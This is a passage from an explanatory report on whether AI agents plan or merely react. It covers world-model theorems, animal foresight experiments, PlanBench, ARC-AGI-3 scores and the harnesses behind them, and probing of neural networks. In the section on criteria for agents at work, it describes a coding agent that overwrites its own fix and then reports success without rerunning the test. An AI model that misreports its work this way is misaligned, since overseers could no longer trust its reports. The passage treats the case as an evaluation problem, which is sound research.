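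It is also unclear whether the networks are purely reactive, because researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside chess networks. Even a purely reactive grandmaster would owe its strength to the fact that chess is unusually stable, with rules and an aim that never change. Developers can put enormous effort into working out good moves because the same answers will be useful in every future game.

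### How large the tables become when goals vary

A general system would keep receiving new goals, and its lookup table would need a different set of reactions for each one. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the lookup table for one fixed goal needs only 20 entries, one action for each state. The next table shows what happens when the goal can vary.

| What the system stores | Calculation | Entries |
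|---|---|---|
| A transition model, with the probability of every next state | 20 states × 5 actions × 20 next states | 2,000 |
| A separate table for every sequence of five target states | 20^5 sequences × 20 states | 64,000,000 |
| A table for each target state, plus a pointer to the current target | 20 targets × 20 states | 400 |

Comparing the model with the separate tables makes planning look essential. The model is 32,000 times smaller, and a planner can use it to work out how to follow any of the 3.2 million sequences.

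But the system can keep one table for each target, rather than one for each sequence, and a pointer that records which target comes next. When it reaches a target, it advances the pointer and switches tables. It needs the pointer because the right action depends on what the agent has already done as well as on where it is. A cleaning robot in the hall, for example, should go to the kitchen only if it hasn't already cleaned it. With that small amount of memory, 400 entries are enough, which is fewer than the model needs. So a long list of targets is not in itself a reason to plan.

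This shortcut fails when the agent has to choose its course as a whole. Suppose someone has to visit any bank and then go home. A rule that always heads for the nearest bank may lead them away from home, while a planner would pick one on the way.

Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine itself, which takes a series of steps that must all succeed, or find an engineer. One table could list the repair steps and another could direct the robot to an engineer, but neither would show which option to attempt. If the repair has five steps and each works 90% of the time, the repair succeeds about 59% of the time, so a robot with a 70% chance of finding an engineer should look for one. If each step works 95% of the time, the repair succeeds about 77% of the time, and the robot should do it itself.

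With 20 states, there are about five trillion ways to pair one five-target sequence with another. A reactive system would need either a stored answer for each pair or a compact way of producing the answers. The transition model provides a compact way, since a planner can multiply the probabilities along each sequence and compare the results. This takes computing time, because the planner must do the calculation for every decision.

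A designer could also give the reactive system the success rate of each course of action, so that it only had to compare two numbers. But a success rate is a prediction of an action's outcome, so the system would then hold part of a world model. Any system able to make such choices well may therefore have to contain a model in some form.

### What competence at many goals requires

Richens and colleagues proved a version of this for any agent that is competent enough, however its developers designed or trained it.

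They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that its probabilities never change, that the agent can see the current state and that it can get from any state to any other. The simplest goals are to reach a target state now, at the next step or eventually. These can be combined into a sequence, and the number of sub-goals in the sequence, *n*, is its goal depth. A goal can also allow alternative sequences, as with the robot that may repair the machine or find an engineer.

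An agent here is any rule that chooses an action based on a goal and the history so far. Richens and colleagues measure its competence by the greatest goal depth it can handle and by a failure rate, δ. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

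The proof works by offering the agent either-or goals and seeing which alternative it pursues. Suppose an observer wants to know the probability that pressing a reset button restarts a jammed machine. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can satisfy in either of these ways:

- Begin with action *a*, then press the button in ten jams and get at most *k* restarts.
- Begin with action *b*, then press the button in ten jams and get more than *k* restarts.

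The observer needs to see only the opening action, because it shows which alternative the agent has chosen. The observer repeats the question with *k* at 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the true probability of a restart is 0.3, the chance of at most two restarts in ten is 38%, so a perfect agent begins with *b* when *k* is 2. The chance of at most three is 65%, so it begins with *a* when *k* is 3. This switch at three restarts out of ten gives an estimate of 0.3. By repeating the process for every combination of state, action and next state, the observer can recover the whole transition model.

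An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise. More trials make the estimate more precise but require greater goal depth. Each trial contains two sub-goals (pressing the button in a jam and getting a particular result), and the opening action adds one more, so ten trials have a depth of 21.

Theorem 1 in the paper limits how far the estimate P̂ can be from the true probability P:

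|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table gives the largest possible error in four cases.

| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Goal depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 11 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 101 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.015 |

At depth 11, the agent's choices show only that the probability is between about 0.26 and 0.74. At depth 101 the range is much narrower, with a largest possible error of 0.07. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must contain an accurate model if it maintains that rate at sufficient depth. At depth 901, its largest possible error would also be 0.07.

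In the last row, the possible error of 0.015 is larger than the probability itself, so an agent that meets this standard might treat a 1% event as impossible. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that only agents that are close to perfect or can handle very deep goals need to learn about rare events. In the coffee shop, foresight was worthwhile because a supplier went bankrupt, which is usually rare. A system could therefore be competent at many long tasks and still not know enough to prepare for the bankruptcy.

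Theorem 2 shows that even a perfect myopic agent, whose goals must come true immediately after its first action, need not have a world model. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that is. For instance, if every action has the same effect, any choice is optimal, and the probabilities cannot be inferred from the agent's choices. So the need for a model comes from goals that extend over several steps.

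Richens and colleagues argue that the good regulator theorem of 1970 shows only, under strong assumptions, that a good controller has a deterministic policy. The theorem is often cited as proof that the controller must contain a model of the system it controls, but the policy could be to do the same thing in every state, which would hardly count as a model. Their own proof is more informative because it recovers the environment's transition probabilities.

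### How well the result holds up

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, and then queried them about goals with depths from 10 to 600.

The average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for the least experienced agents at a depth of 10 and 0.031 for the most experienced agents at depths of 200 or more. Most of the improvement came from experience. More experience alone reduced the error to 0.066, while deeper questions alone reduced it only to 0.155.

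Although all the agents failed completely at some goals and so did not meet the theorem's conditions, they did well enough on average for the method to recover a fairly accurate model. However, each agent had an explicit world model and used it to plan. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from the choices of an agent known to have one, but not that agents trained without an explicit model acquire one.

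Cifuentes has since extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. These agents need a failure rate below one half, because an agent could reach one half by tossing a coin between the two alternatives, without knowing anything about the probabilities. The limits on the error are also looser for agents that choose partly at random, so they can need a less accurate model, but they still need one.

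Cifuentes also simplified the questions. In the original method, one question can contain an enormous number of sequences, because every order in which the restarts could occur counts as a separate sequence. The new method compares two sequences, such as one restart against several failures in a row. If the probability of a restart is 0.3, three failures in a row are more likely than one restart (34% against 30%), but four are less likely (24%). A perfect agent's choices in these two cases show that the probability is between about 0.28 and 0.32. The theorem therefore now applies to agents that are competent at a much smaller set of goals.

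The extension to environments that the agent cannot fully observe is less convincing as a claim about real agents. The proof works even if all states look the same to the agent, so that it can never tell where it is. Cifuentes explains that the test goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. The goals also have no time limit, so the agent can wander at random until it reaches the right state, and its only real decision is which alternative to choose at the start. A penalty for delay might make the result false. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent would not always need to know the true probabilities.

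### What adapting to a new environment requires

So far the goals have changed while the environment has stayed the same. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) studied the reverse. They proved that, in almost all the decision problems they considered, an agent that makes good decisions after a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model.

A causal model predicts the effects of interventions, as well as which things tend to occur together. Richens and Everitt illustrate this with a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received an unfamiliar treatment. If the treatment lowers fevers, a doctor who knows only that infection and fever go together will miss infections on this ward, while one who knows that infection causes fever and that the treatment suppresses it will look for other signs.

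The proof resembles the later one. An observer applies different mixtures of changes to the environment and notes where the agent's best decision switches. The observer can infer from these switching points which variables affect which, and how strongly. If the agent's decisions fall slightly short of the best possible, the recovered model has errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that a good causal model is enough to make good decisions after such changes.

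"Adaptation" has a narrower meaning in the theorem than it usually does. The agent is told what has changed and must then act well immediately, without experimenting. The adaptive system in the coffee shop instead learns from the new supplier's first delivery. The theorem doesn't imply that this system needs a causal model, because the system can make mistakes while it learns. Whether a system needs a model therefore depends on how much harm its mistakes would do. A shop can get by with an empty shelf for nine days, but a doctor cannot try treatments at random to see which patients recover.

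Richens and colleagues combined the two results and inferred that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose an agent can see the air pressure and the needle of a barometer. It could learn the probabilities of how the two change together after each of its actions, and that would be enough to plan for any goal involving them. But those probabilities might not show whether the pressure moves the needle or the needle moves the pressure, which the agent would need to know to adapt if someone pushed the needle by hand.

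If this is right, an agent that adapts without trial and error needs to know everything about its environment that a planner does, and more, so adaptation is not always easier than planning. But the inference combines theorems about different kinds of problem. The 2024 proof covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as a diagnosis, while the 2025 proof covers agents whose actions change the state of their environment. Richens and Everitt expected their 2024 result to extend to such agents but did not prove it.

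Richens and colleagues point out that no agent can guarantee good results on long tasks in domains where it isn't feasible to learn how things work. A planner in such a domain would also have to adapt, learning as it went along and only as fast as the environment returned results.

### Containing a model without using it

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, but this does not prove that general agents must plan. Their theorem concerns what information an agent's policy contains. They state explicitly that it does not show how the agent uses that information, or whether it uses it for planning.

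One example of the difference is a huge lookup table that lists the correct opening action for every either-or question about the jammed machine. Anyone could read the probability of a restart from the row where the answer changes from *b* to *a*, so by the theorem's standard the table contains a world model. But a system that uses the table only finds the right row and takes the action listed there, without predicting a restart or comparing two courses of action.

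Conversely, an agent might have an accurate world model but make mistakes when planning with it, and so fail to meet the theorem's standard of competence. Poor choices therefore do not prove that an agent lacks a model. Nor do good choices prove that it plans, because the lookup system would act identically to a planner with the same information on every goal in the table. Their behaviour could differ only if they received a goal outside the table or the environment changed.

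## Behavioural tests that separate planning from reaction

For almost a century, psychologists have looked for planning in animals by changing their goals or environment. They let an animal learn a task, change one fact about the task, and watch what the animal does before it can learn from new rewards or failures.

The method works because planners and habits store different things. Suppose a rat has learned that pressing a lever delivers a food pellet 80% of the time, and it values a pellet at 10. A planner stores these two numbers separately and multiplies them when deciding, which gives 8. A habit stores only the 8, which summarises how well pressing has worked so far. If the pellets then make the rat ill and their value falls to −5, the planner's result immediately changes to −4. The habit's value stays at 8 until the rat has pressed the lever again and eaten the pellet. Researchers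 call planning model-based control and habit model-free control.

### Latent learning and devaluation

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik (1930) ran rats once a day through a maze with 14 choice points. One group always found food at the end and another never did. A third group found nothing for ten days and then found food on the eleventh. On the twelfth day, the third group made about as few errors as the rats that had always found food. If food strengthened correct turns a little at a time, the third group should have improved slowly from the eleventh day, as the first group had from the start. Tolman concluded that the rats had learned the layout while wandering through the maze unrewarded, and used it once they had a reason to. Psychologists call this latent learning.

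The result is not decisive. The unrewarded rats had also improved a little, so something, perhaps getting out of the maze, was already rewarding them. Food might then have made them act more vigorously on weak habits they already had.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) used a better controlled test, called outcome devaluation. They trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food while a second kind arrived for free, then made one of the foods unpleasant by pairing it with illness. When the rats got the lever back, it no longer delivered food. Rats that had fallen ill after eating the lever's food pressed less than rats that had fallen ill after eating the free food.

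The lever gave no food during the test, so the rats could not have learned to press less by tasting the food after each press. The comparison with the free food shows that illness alone did not make the rats press less. In a follow-up, Adams (1982) found that devaluing the food reduced pressing in rats trained with 100 rewarded presses, but not in rats trained with 500. So the same behaviour can depend on its expected result at first and become a habit with practice.

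An agent can also pass both tests without working through a sequence of steps. It can store how often each action leads to each later situation, and multiply those frequencies by what each situation is currently worth. This stored table is called a successor representation. If food appears in a corner of a maze or becomes poisonous, the agent's choices change immediately. But if someone blocks a corridor, the stored frequencies are wrong and the agent has to relearn them from experience, while a planner that knows about the block can work out another route. Ida Momennejad and colleagues (2017) tested people with both kinds of change. Participants adjusted better when the rewards changed than when the connections between situations did, which suggests that human choices rely partly on such stored predictions. A strong test of planning therefore changes the connections between situations as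 well as the rewards.

### The two-step task

Nathaniel Daw and colleagues (2011) designed a task that allows such a comparison on every turn. A player first chooses between options A and B. A leads to the left room 70% of the time and to the right room otherwise, and B does the reverse. Each room offers two more options, whose chances of paying out drift slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

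Suppose A leads to the left room 70% of the time and to the right room 30%, and B does the reverse. The best option in the left room wins 60% of the time, and the best one in the right room wins 30%. A planner calculates that A is worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51 and B is worth 0.39, so it chooses A. This time A leads to the right room, and the player wins there. If the win raises the planner's estimate for the right room to 80%, A is worth 0.66 and B is worth 0.74, so the planner switches to B. A player acting from habit stays with A, because choosing A was just followed by a win.

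| Room that the first choice led to | Result | Next first choice, from habit | Next first choice, from planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual one | Win | Repeat | Repeat |
| The usual one | No win | Switch | Switch |
| The unusual one | Win | Repeat | Switch |
| The unusual one | No win | Switch | Repeat |

Daw and colleagues tested 17 people, who showed a mixture of the two patterns. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare (2020) later found that people who received clearer instructions behaved much more like planners, so some of the apparent habit may have come from misunderstanding the task.

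Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan (2015) showed that a player could also produce the planning pattern without planning, by noticing which room had been giving rewards recently and following a rule such as "when the right room is giving rewards, choose B". This is a reactive rule with a little memory. Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) used a model-free learning method to train a neural network with memory on many rounds of the task, then froze its parameters. The network still showed the planner's pattern, although nobody had given it a planning procedure. It might have learned to plan internally or learned a sophisticated habit, and the researchers could not tell which from its choices alone.

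### Do animals prepare for tomorrow?

The two-step task tests planning only one step ahead. The psychologist Endel Tulving based a test of longer foresight, the "spoon test", on an Estonian children's story. In the story, a girl dreams of a party where she can't eat the chocolate pudding because she has no spoon, so the next night she takes a spoon to bed. An animal passes the test if it obtains something now that it will need only later, in another place.

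Caroline Raby and colleagues (2007) tested whether western scrub-jays plan for the next morning. For six days each bird spent its mornings in one of two rooms. It got ground pine nuts for breakfast in one room and nothing in the other. One evening the experimenters unexpectedly gave the birds whole nuts, which they could store in either room. The birds stored about three times as many in the room without breakfast. In a second experiment one room served peanuts and the other dog food, and the birds stored mainly the food that each room lacked. Both rooms provided breakfast, so the jays could not simply have been storing food wherever they had gone hungry. Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis (2008) suggested that the jays might be following another simple rule, to spread each type of food around, which would prepare them for the next morning without their thinking about it.

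Jays store food in the wild, so they might have evolved specialised rules for it. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) therefore tested five ravens on skills they don't need in nature. The birds learned to open a box of food by dropping a stone into it. The experimenters removed the box and later offered a tray with the stone and three useless objects, 15 minutes before the box came back. A bird that picked at random would have taken the stone a quarter of the time, but the ravens took it and used it about four times in five. They did about as well with a token that they could exchange for food, and slightly better when the wait was 17 hours. They also usually chose the useful object over a small piece of food that they could have eaten at once.

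Johan Lind (2018), in "What can associative learning do for planning?", simulated these experiments and similar ones with apes, using a learner that never considers the future. In his model, an object gains value when something valuable follows it:

Δw(S) = α · [ u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S) ]

Here w(S) is the learned value of a stimulus S, such as the stone, and S′ is the stimulus that follows. u(S′) is the inborn value of S′, w(S′) is its learned value, and α sets the speed of learning. If the food in the box is worth 10 and α is 0.2, the stone's value is 2 after the bird has used it once, 3.6 after two uses and about 8.9 after ten. The value of picking up the stone rises in a similar way.

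When the stone appears on the tray, the simulated bird takes it because taking stones has led to large rewards, whether or not a box is coming. It prefers the stone to a small piece of food worth 2 for the same reason, so apparent self-control doesn't require thinking about the future. The length of the wait makes no difference, provided the bird keeps the stone. Lind's simulated animals reproduced the main pattern of the real animals' choices.

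The model shows that associative learning is enough to produce the behaviour, but not that ravens rely on it. Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Suddendorf had already criticised the raven study on similar grounds, and Osvath and Kabadayi (2018) defended their conclusion in "Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly". An experiment with New Caledonian crows answered the objection more directly. Markus Boeckle and colleagues (2020) used several tools, each of which had been useful before with a different apparatus. They showed a crow one apparatus, offered it a choice of five objects five minutes later, and gave it access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. The crows chose the tool for the apparatus they had seen, so a general liking for once-useful tools cannot explain the result. A more specific association could explain it, if seeing an apparatus makes the matching tool more attractive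 for a while.

A still more demanding version of the raven experiment could go like this:

1. The ravens learn that stones open a red box and sticks open a blue one, with equal practice and equal food.
2. With no tools present, they learn that a bell comes before the red box and a whistle before the blue one.
3. After a full meal, they hear the bell while a stone and a stick lie on a tray and no box is in sight.
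4. The experimenters count only the first choice.

A raven that judges tools by past reward has no reason to prefer either tool. It has never been rewarded for picking up a stone after a bell, so it cannot have a habit of doing so, and the meal removes any present hunger. A raven that plans will take the stone. A raven could also choose the stone through two associations, from the bell to the red box and from the box to stones, but a system that predicts the box from the bell and picks the tool the box will require has come close to planning.

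### Familiar problems under unfamiliar names

Past learning is much harder to rule out in language models than in laboratory rats. An experimenter controls what a rat has learned, but a language model may have read thousands of solutions to a problem before anyone tests it. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues introduced PlanBench in 2022 partly to test whether models could plan without relying on solutions they had already seen.

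PlanBench's best-known problems come from Blocksworld, in which a hand that holds one block at a time has to rearrange stacks of blocks. The model receives the rules, the starting position and the goal, and has to write a complete plan, which a program checks. "Mystery Blocksworld" keeps the same logic and solutions but changes the words. Picking up a block becomes "attack", putting it down becomes "succumb", and a block on top of another "craves" it.

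A conventional planning program does equally well on block-stacking problems when the words in them are changed, because it uses only the logical relations between actions and their effects. A system that recalls text about stacking blocks should fail on the renamed problems. With one worked example in its prompt, GPT-4 solved about 34% of the ordinary problems and 4% of the renamed ones, which was good evidence that its success depended heavily on familiar wording.

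That result is now out of date. Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) found that o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. It solved 37.3% when the names were random strings of letters, so the misleading meanings of words such as "attack" were not its only difficulty. It solved about 24% of ordinary problems that needed plans of at least 20 steps.

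Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp repeated the comparison in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, with harder problems from a planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many of the ordinary versions as LAMA, a well-known planning program. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 all did worse when the names were meaningless, but the drop was smaller than for earlier models.

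Even a large drop in accuracy under new names would not prove that a model cannot plan. A person reasoning about objects that crave one another would also make more mistakes, because keeping track of strange terms takes effort. Success under new names would not prove that a model can plan either, since it might recognise Mystery Blocksworld, which has been public for years, and translate it back into blocks. PlanBench also gives the model everything a planner needs, whereas an agent in an unfamiliar setting has to find out the rules, and perhaps the goal, for itself.

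### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, presents 135 small games that withhold both. Each shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a cell, but gets no instructions and no statement of the aim. The foundation describes four abilities that the games require:

- exploring, since the player learns only by acting
- modelling, which means working out rules that predict what each action will do
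- setting a goal by identifying what would count as winning
- planning a route to that goal, and correcting it when something unexpected happens

The designers avoided letters, numbers and cultural symbols, and tried to make every game different from the others and from existing video games. To limit wins by luck, they decided that a program pressing random keys should complete a level at most once in 10,000 attempts, although they allowed easier tutorial levels. Random play completes the first level of one game, ls20, once in 355 attempts.

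Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them could finish. Their results also set the standard for scoring. If *h* is the number of actions a fairly efficient human took to complete a level and *a* is the number the AI took, the level score is based on (h/a)². An AI that takes 40 actions where the human took 20 gets 25%. The foundation normally stops a model after five times as many actions as the human took, which would score about 4%. Later levels count for more because they combine what players learned in earlier ones. In a game with five levels, perfect play on the first three earns 6/15 of the total, or 40%.

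This way of scoring penalises only moves made in the game, so a model can simulate a thousand moves internally without lowering its score. That favours planning over trial and error. But an agent that guesses the rules correctly because the game resembles its training data also needs few moves, so the scoring favours good guesses too.

The scores rose quickly. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave the best reported result at first as 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. After rescoring in April, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%. The next table gives the main results since then. The public games are easier than the semi-private ones, which the foundation keeps for testing models. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games.

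| Month in 2026 | Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | Semi-private | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's, with reasoning kept | Public | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | Semi-private | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
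| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |

A score of 100% means matching an efficient player on every level, which is better than most people do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scores 48% on the public games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra's action count on each level with the median among people who completed it. At its highest reasoning setting, with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

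### Why the harness made so much difference

The two Astra scores come from the same model on the same games. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and summarises long histories, using features that OpenAI built for its models.

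In July, OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores and found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the oldest moves disappeared as well. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material nearly tripled the score and cut the model's output to about a sixth.

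A planner that loses its plan after each move looks much like a reactive system. Low scores on the standard harness were therefore weak evidence that models could not plan, since losing memory would also produce them. The gap also doesn't measure how much Astra plans, because the retained reasoning, which ARC Prize cannot see, could include discovered rules and failed experiments as well as plans for the next ten moves.

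Preserving state made more difference to Astra's scores than raising its reasoning effort. With the Provider Adapter, which preserves state, Astra got 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none" and between 98% and 99.9% at every other setting. With the standard harness, it got 35.2% at "none", 17.5% at "low" and 62.7% at "max". Astra could still have used its notes or planned internally at "none", so we can't conclude that it won by reaction alone.

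The apparent trend also depends on the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% used figures from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is still very large.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general features that any customer can use but rejects harnesses designed for the benchmark. The distinction matters because people can put their own planning into a harness. On a version of one public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built by Duke University researchers. On another game, it scored 0% with or without that harness.

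### Whether low scores came from perception

A model that cannot tell a wall from a door will fail however well it plans. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) argues that this kind of misperception was the main obstacle for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first level of ls20. When Banwait gave the model the grid as rows of numbers, it took 200 to 300 actions and still failed. Given a picture of the same grid, it needed 12 to 24 actions. When it could also write and run code, it needed six, compared with about ten for a human. Banwait ran only a single trial, so the exact numbers are weak evidence.

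On a harder level, the model used up all its actions without winning when it had only screenshots, but won in six actions when it also had a description of the objects and how they worked. Banwait concludes that the model had been able to plan all along. The trial supports a narrower conclusion, that the model could plan a short route once it had a correct account of the game, because the description spared it from exploring and working out the rules as well as from recognising the objects.

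*DiG-bench* (2026) converted five public ARC-AGI-3 games to text, keeping the logic as close to the original as possible, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level. The text versions could not reproduce puzzles whose logic was spatial, and human players did not have the efficiency advantage they have on the originals. Some of the originals' difficulty therefore probably lies in seeing the board, but the text versions may also have been easier to solve.

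The ARC Prize Foundation disagrees that perception limited the models, citing Opus 4.6's score of 97.1% with the Duke harness. This evidence is weak, because a harness written for particular games could also have helped the model interpret what it saw.

Banwait then built Sarbloh, a system that computes shapes, enclosures and symmetries with ordinary code and passes them to a small open model. It scored 16.53 on the competition's hidden games, using one graphics processor for nine hours. The winner of the competition's first milestone had scored 1.21. Sarbloh's code identified geometry reliably in new games, but its guesses from a single image about what objects could do were right only 6% to 50% of the time, so the model still had to test them by acting. Banwait designed the system for these games, so its score is weaker evidence of general ability than Astra's.

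### Whether high scores came from planning

The best evidence that Astra plans comes from its notes. ARC Prize reports that Astra invented a compact notation for the games and used it to record objects, rules and ordered sequences of actions. In one game it wrote that it would extend one mechanism to length 3, retract a second to 2 and then shorten the first to 1. A system that writes down such a sequence, carries it out and corrects it when the board changes unexpectedly closely fits the definition of planning.

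In another test, Astra had a sandbox in which it could run its own code. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes and others to handle combat and moving patrols. It also wrote one to compare its predictions with what happened. The search ran in code the model had written, so it is easier to verify than planning inside a network.

ARC Prize found that once a frontier model has understood a game's rules, it usually completes the game about as efficiently as a human. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it won. The abrupt improvement resembles that of Tolman's rats and suggests that the AI has a model of the game that it can use as soon as that model is good enough. But the games do not include Tolman's control. To add it, testers could let the AI learn a level, tell it that a different object now wins, and record its next route without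 letting it explore again. They could also close a passage and see whether the AI avoids it from the first move.

Training on similar games could also explain high scores. Developers have known the format since its release and could have generated large numbers of practice games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Opus 5 and describes a test on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, which looks more like recognition than discovery. It did worse than Opus 4.8 in a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on this type of game, though his test cannot show what Anthropic trained it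 on.

If that is what happened, the model may have learned reactions or a set of likely rules that make planning easier, much as experienced human players do. Either would weaken the claim that it can plan anywhere. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules, no element of chance and a definite way to win, whereas a coffee shop owner has to deal with suppliers who might go bankrupt and decide what success means.

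### Criteria for agents at work

Outside games, most tests of AI agents record only whether the task succeeded. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, propose a set of scores for the whole run of actions, each obtained by changing one feature of a task and comparing the results:

- For context sensitivity, testers make relevant and irrelevant edits to the request. A good agent changes its behaviour only for the relevant ones.
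- For temporal continuity, they insert facts that contradict later information, or lengthen the session until early material no longer fits in the model's context.
- For coordination between tools or senses, they remove all but one source of information and check whether the full set works better than the best single source.
- For adaptive interaction, they insert different kinds of error into the results of the agent's tools and see whether it changes strategy.
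- For metacognitive monitoring, meaning how well the agent keeps track of its own reliability, they vary the difficulty and include impossible tasks.

Upreti and colleagues illustrate the need for separate scores with a coding agent that has to repair a failing test. The agent makes a correct change, sees a new failure, and overwrites the change while trying to fix the new failure. Then it reports success without running the test again. Each action could look reasonable by itself, and an ordinary benchmark would record only a failure. The separate scores would show that the agent forgot its own edit and treated a new error as the old one. They give no experimental results, so it is unclear whether the scores predict how agents fail in practice.

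Adaptive interaction is the criterion they connect with planning. They count an agent as model-free if it retries the same call after an error, and as model-based if it identifies the type of error and switches strategy. The first classification is reasonable, but the second is too generous. A programmer could write a fixed rule for each type of error, and an agent following those rules would switch strategies without predicting anything. The test measures adaptation, because the agent responds after something has gone wrong.

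A test of planning has to reward an agent for acting before a failure occurs. For example, testers could tell the agent at the start of a ten-step job that a database it needs at step eight will close after step five. An agent that only adapts would reach step eight, get an error and look for another source, while an agent that plans would copy the data before the database closes. To rule out a habit of copying everything, the testers would also need jobs in which the database stays open and copying lowers the score.

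A large enough lookup table could still pass any behavioural test, but good tests make that explanation less plausible because the table would need more responses, and more specific ones. Each item in this checklist rules out one rival explanation, so the more items a system satisfies on the same task, the stronger the claim that it plans.

| Evidence | Rival explanation that it excludes |
|---|---|
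| The system acts correctly at once when an outcome loses its value, before it experiences the new outcome | A habit built up by past rewards |
| It acts correctly at once when it learns that a route or link has changed | Stored predictions of where each action usually leads |
| It picks the option that a particular future task needs, when all the options have paid equally well before | A general preference for whatever has been useful |
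| It prepares for a need that it does not have at present | A response to present need |
| It takes precautions before a failure, and only when the failure is likely | A fixed reaction to errors, or constant caution |
| It succeeds when names and appearances change but the logic does not | Reliance on familiar words or images |
| It succeeds at the first attempt on private tasks that differ from its training | Memorised solutions or practice on similar tasks |
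| It uses few actions on tasks that random play almost never solves | Luck or exhaustive trial and error |
| It succeeds with a general-purpose scaffold | Planning by the people who built the scaffold |
| If it fails, it still fails when it can see the situation clearly and keep its notes | Poor perception or memory, mistaken for an inability to plan |
| Altering its internal representation of a future step changes its present action | A response that makes no use of that representation |

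## Evidence of planning inside neural networks

Jane Wang and colleagues trained a network on the two-step task but couldn't tell from its choices alone whether it planned or had learned a sophisticated habit. Researchers with access to a network's internal workings can look for a representation of a future step, alter it, and see whether the network's present action changes.

### Reading activations and changing them

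A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers study these activations in two main ways.

Probing means training a simple model to predict some fact from a network's activations. If a probe can predict the move a chess network will make on its next turn, the activations contain information about that move. Intervention means changing the activations while the network runs and observing how its output changes. Researchers might set some activations to zero, overwrite them with activations from a different input (activation patching) or push them in a chosen direction (steering).

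Probing alone cannot show that a system plans. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6, ... When the model has just written 4, a probe could probably predict that 10 will come three numbers later. But the model can reach 10 by adding two at each step, without representing 10 in advance. The 10 would be planned only if the model already represented it and that representation influenced the numbers before it.

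Activations can also contain information that the network doesn't use. Earlier researchers had asked language models to continue a story with a sentence about a new animal, and trained probes to predict the animal before the sentence began. When Hanna and Ameisen repeated this with Llama-3 8B, the probes scored between 0.6 and 0.7 out of 1 in nearly every layer. They then replaced the activations at the last position in the prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested this way, the output switched to that animal less than 10% of the time. One model had written about "a small, curious fox", a description that fits many animals, so it could have written this without choosing the fox in advance. However, because they replaced activations only at the last position, the test could have missed a choice stored elsewhere.

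### A Sokoban agent that learned to plan

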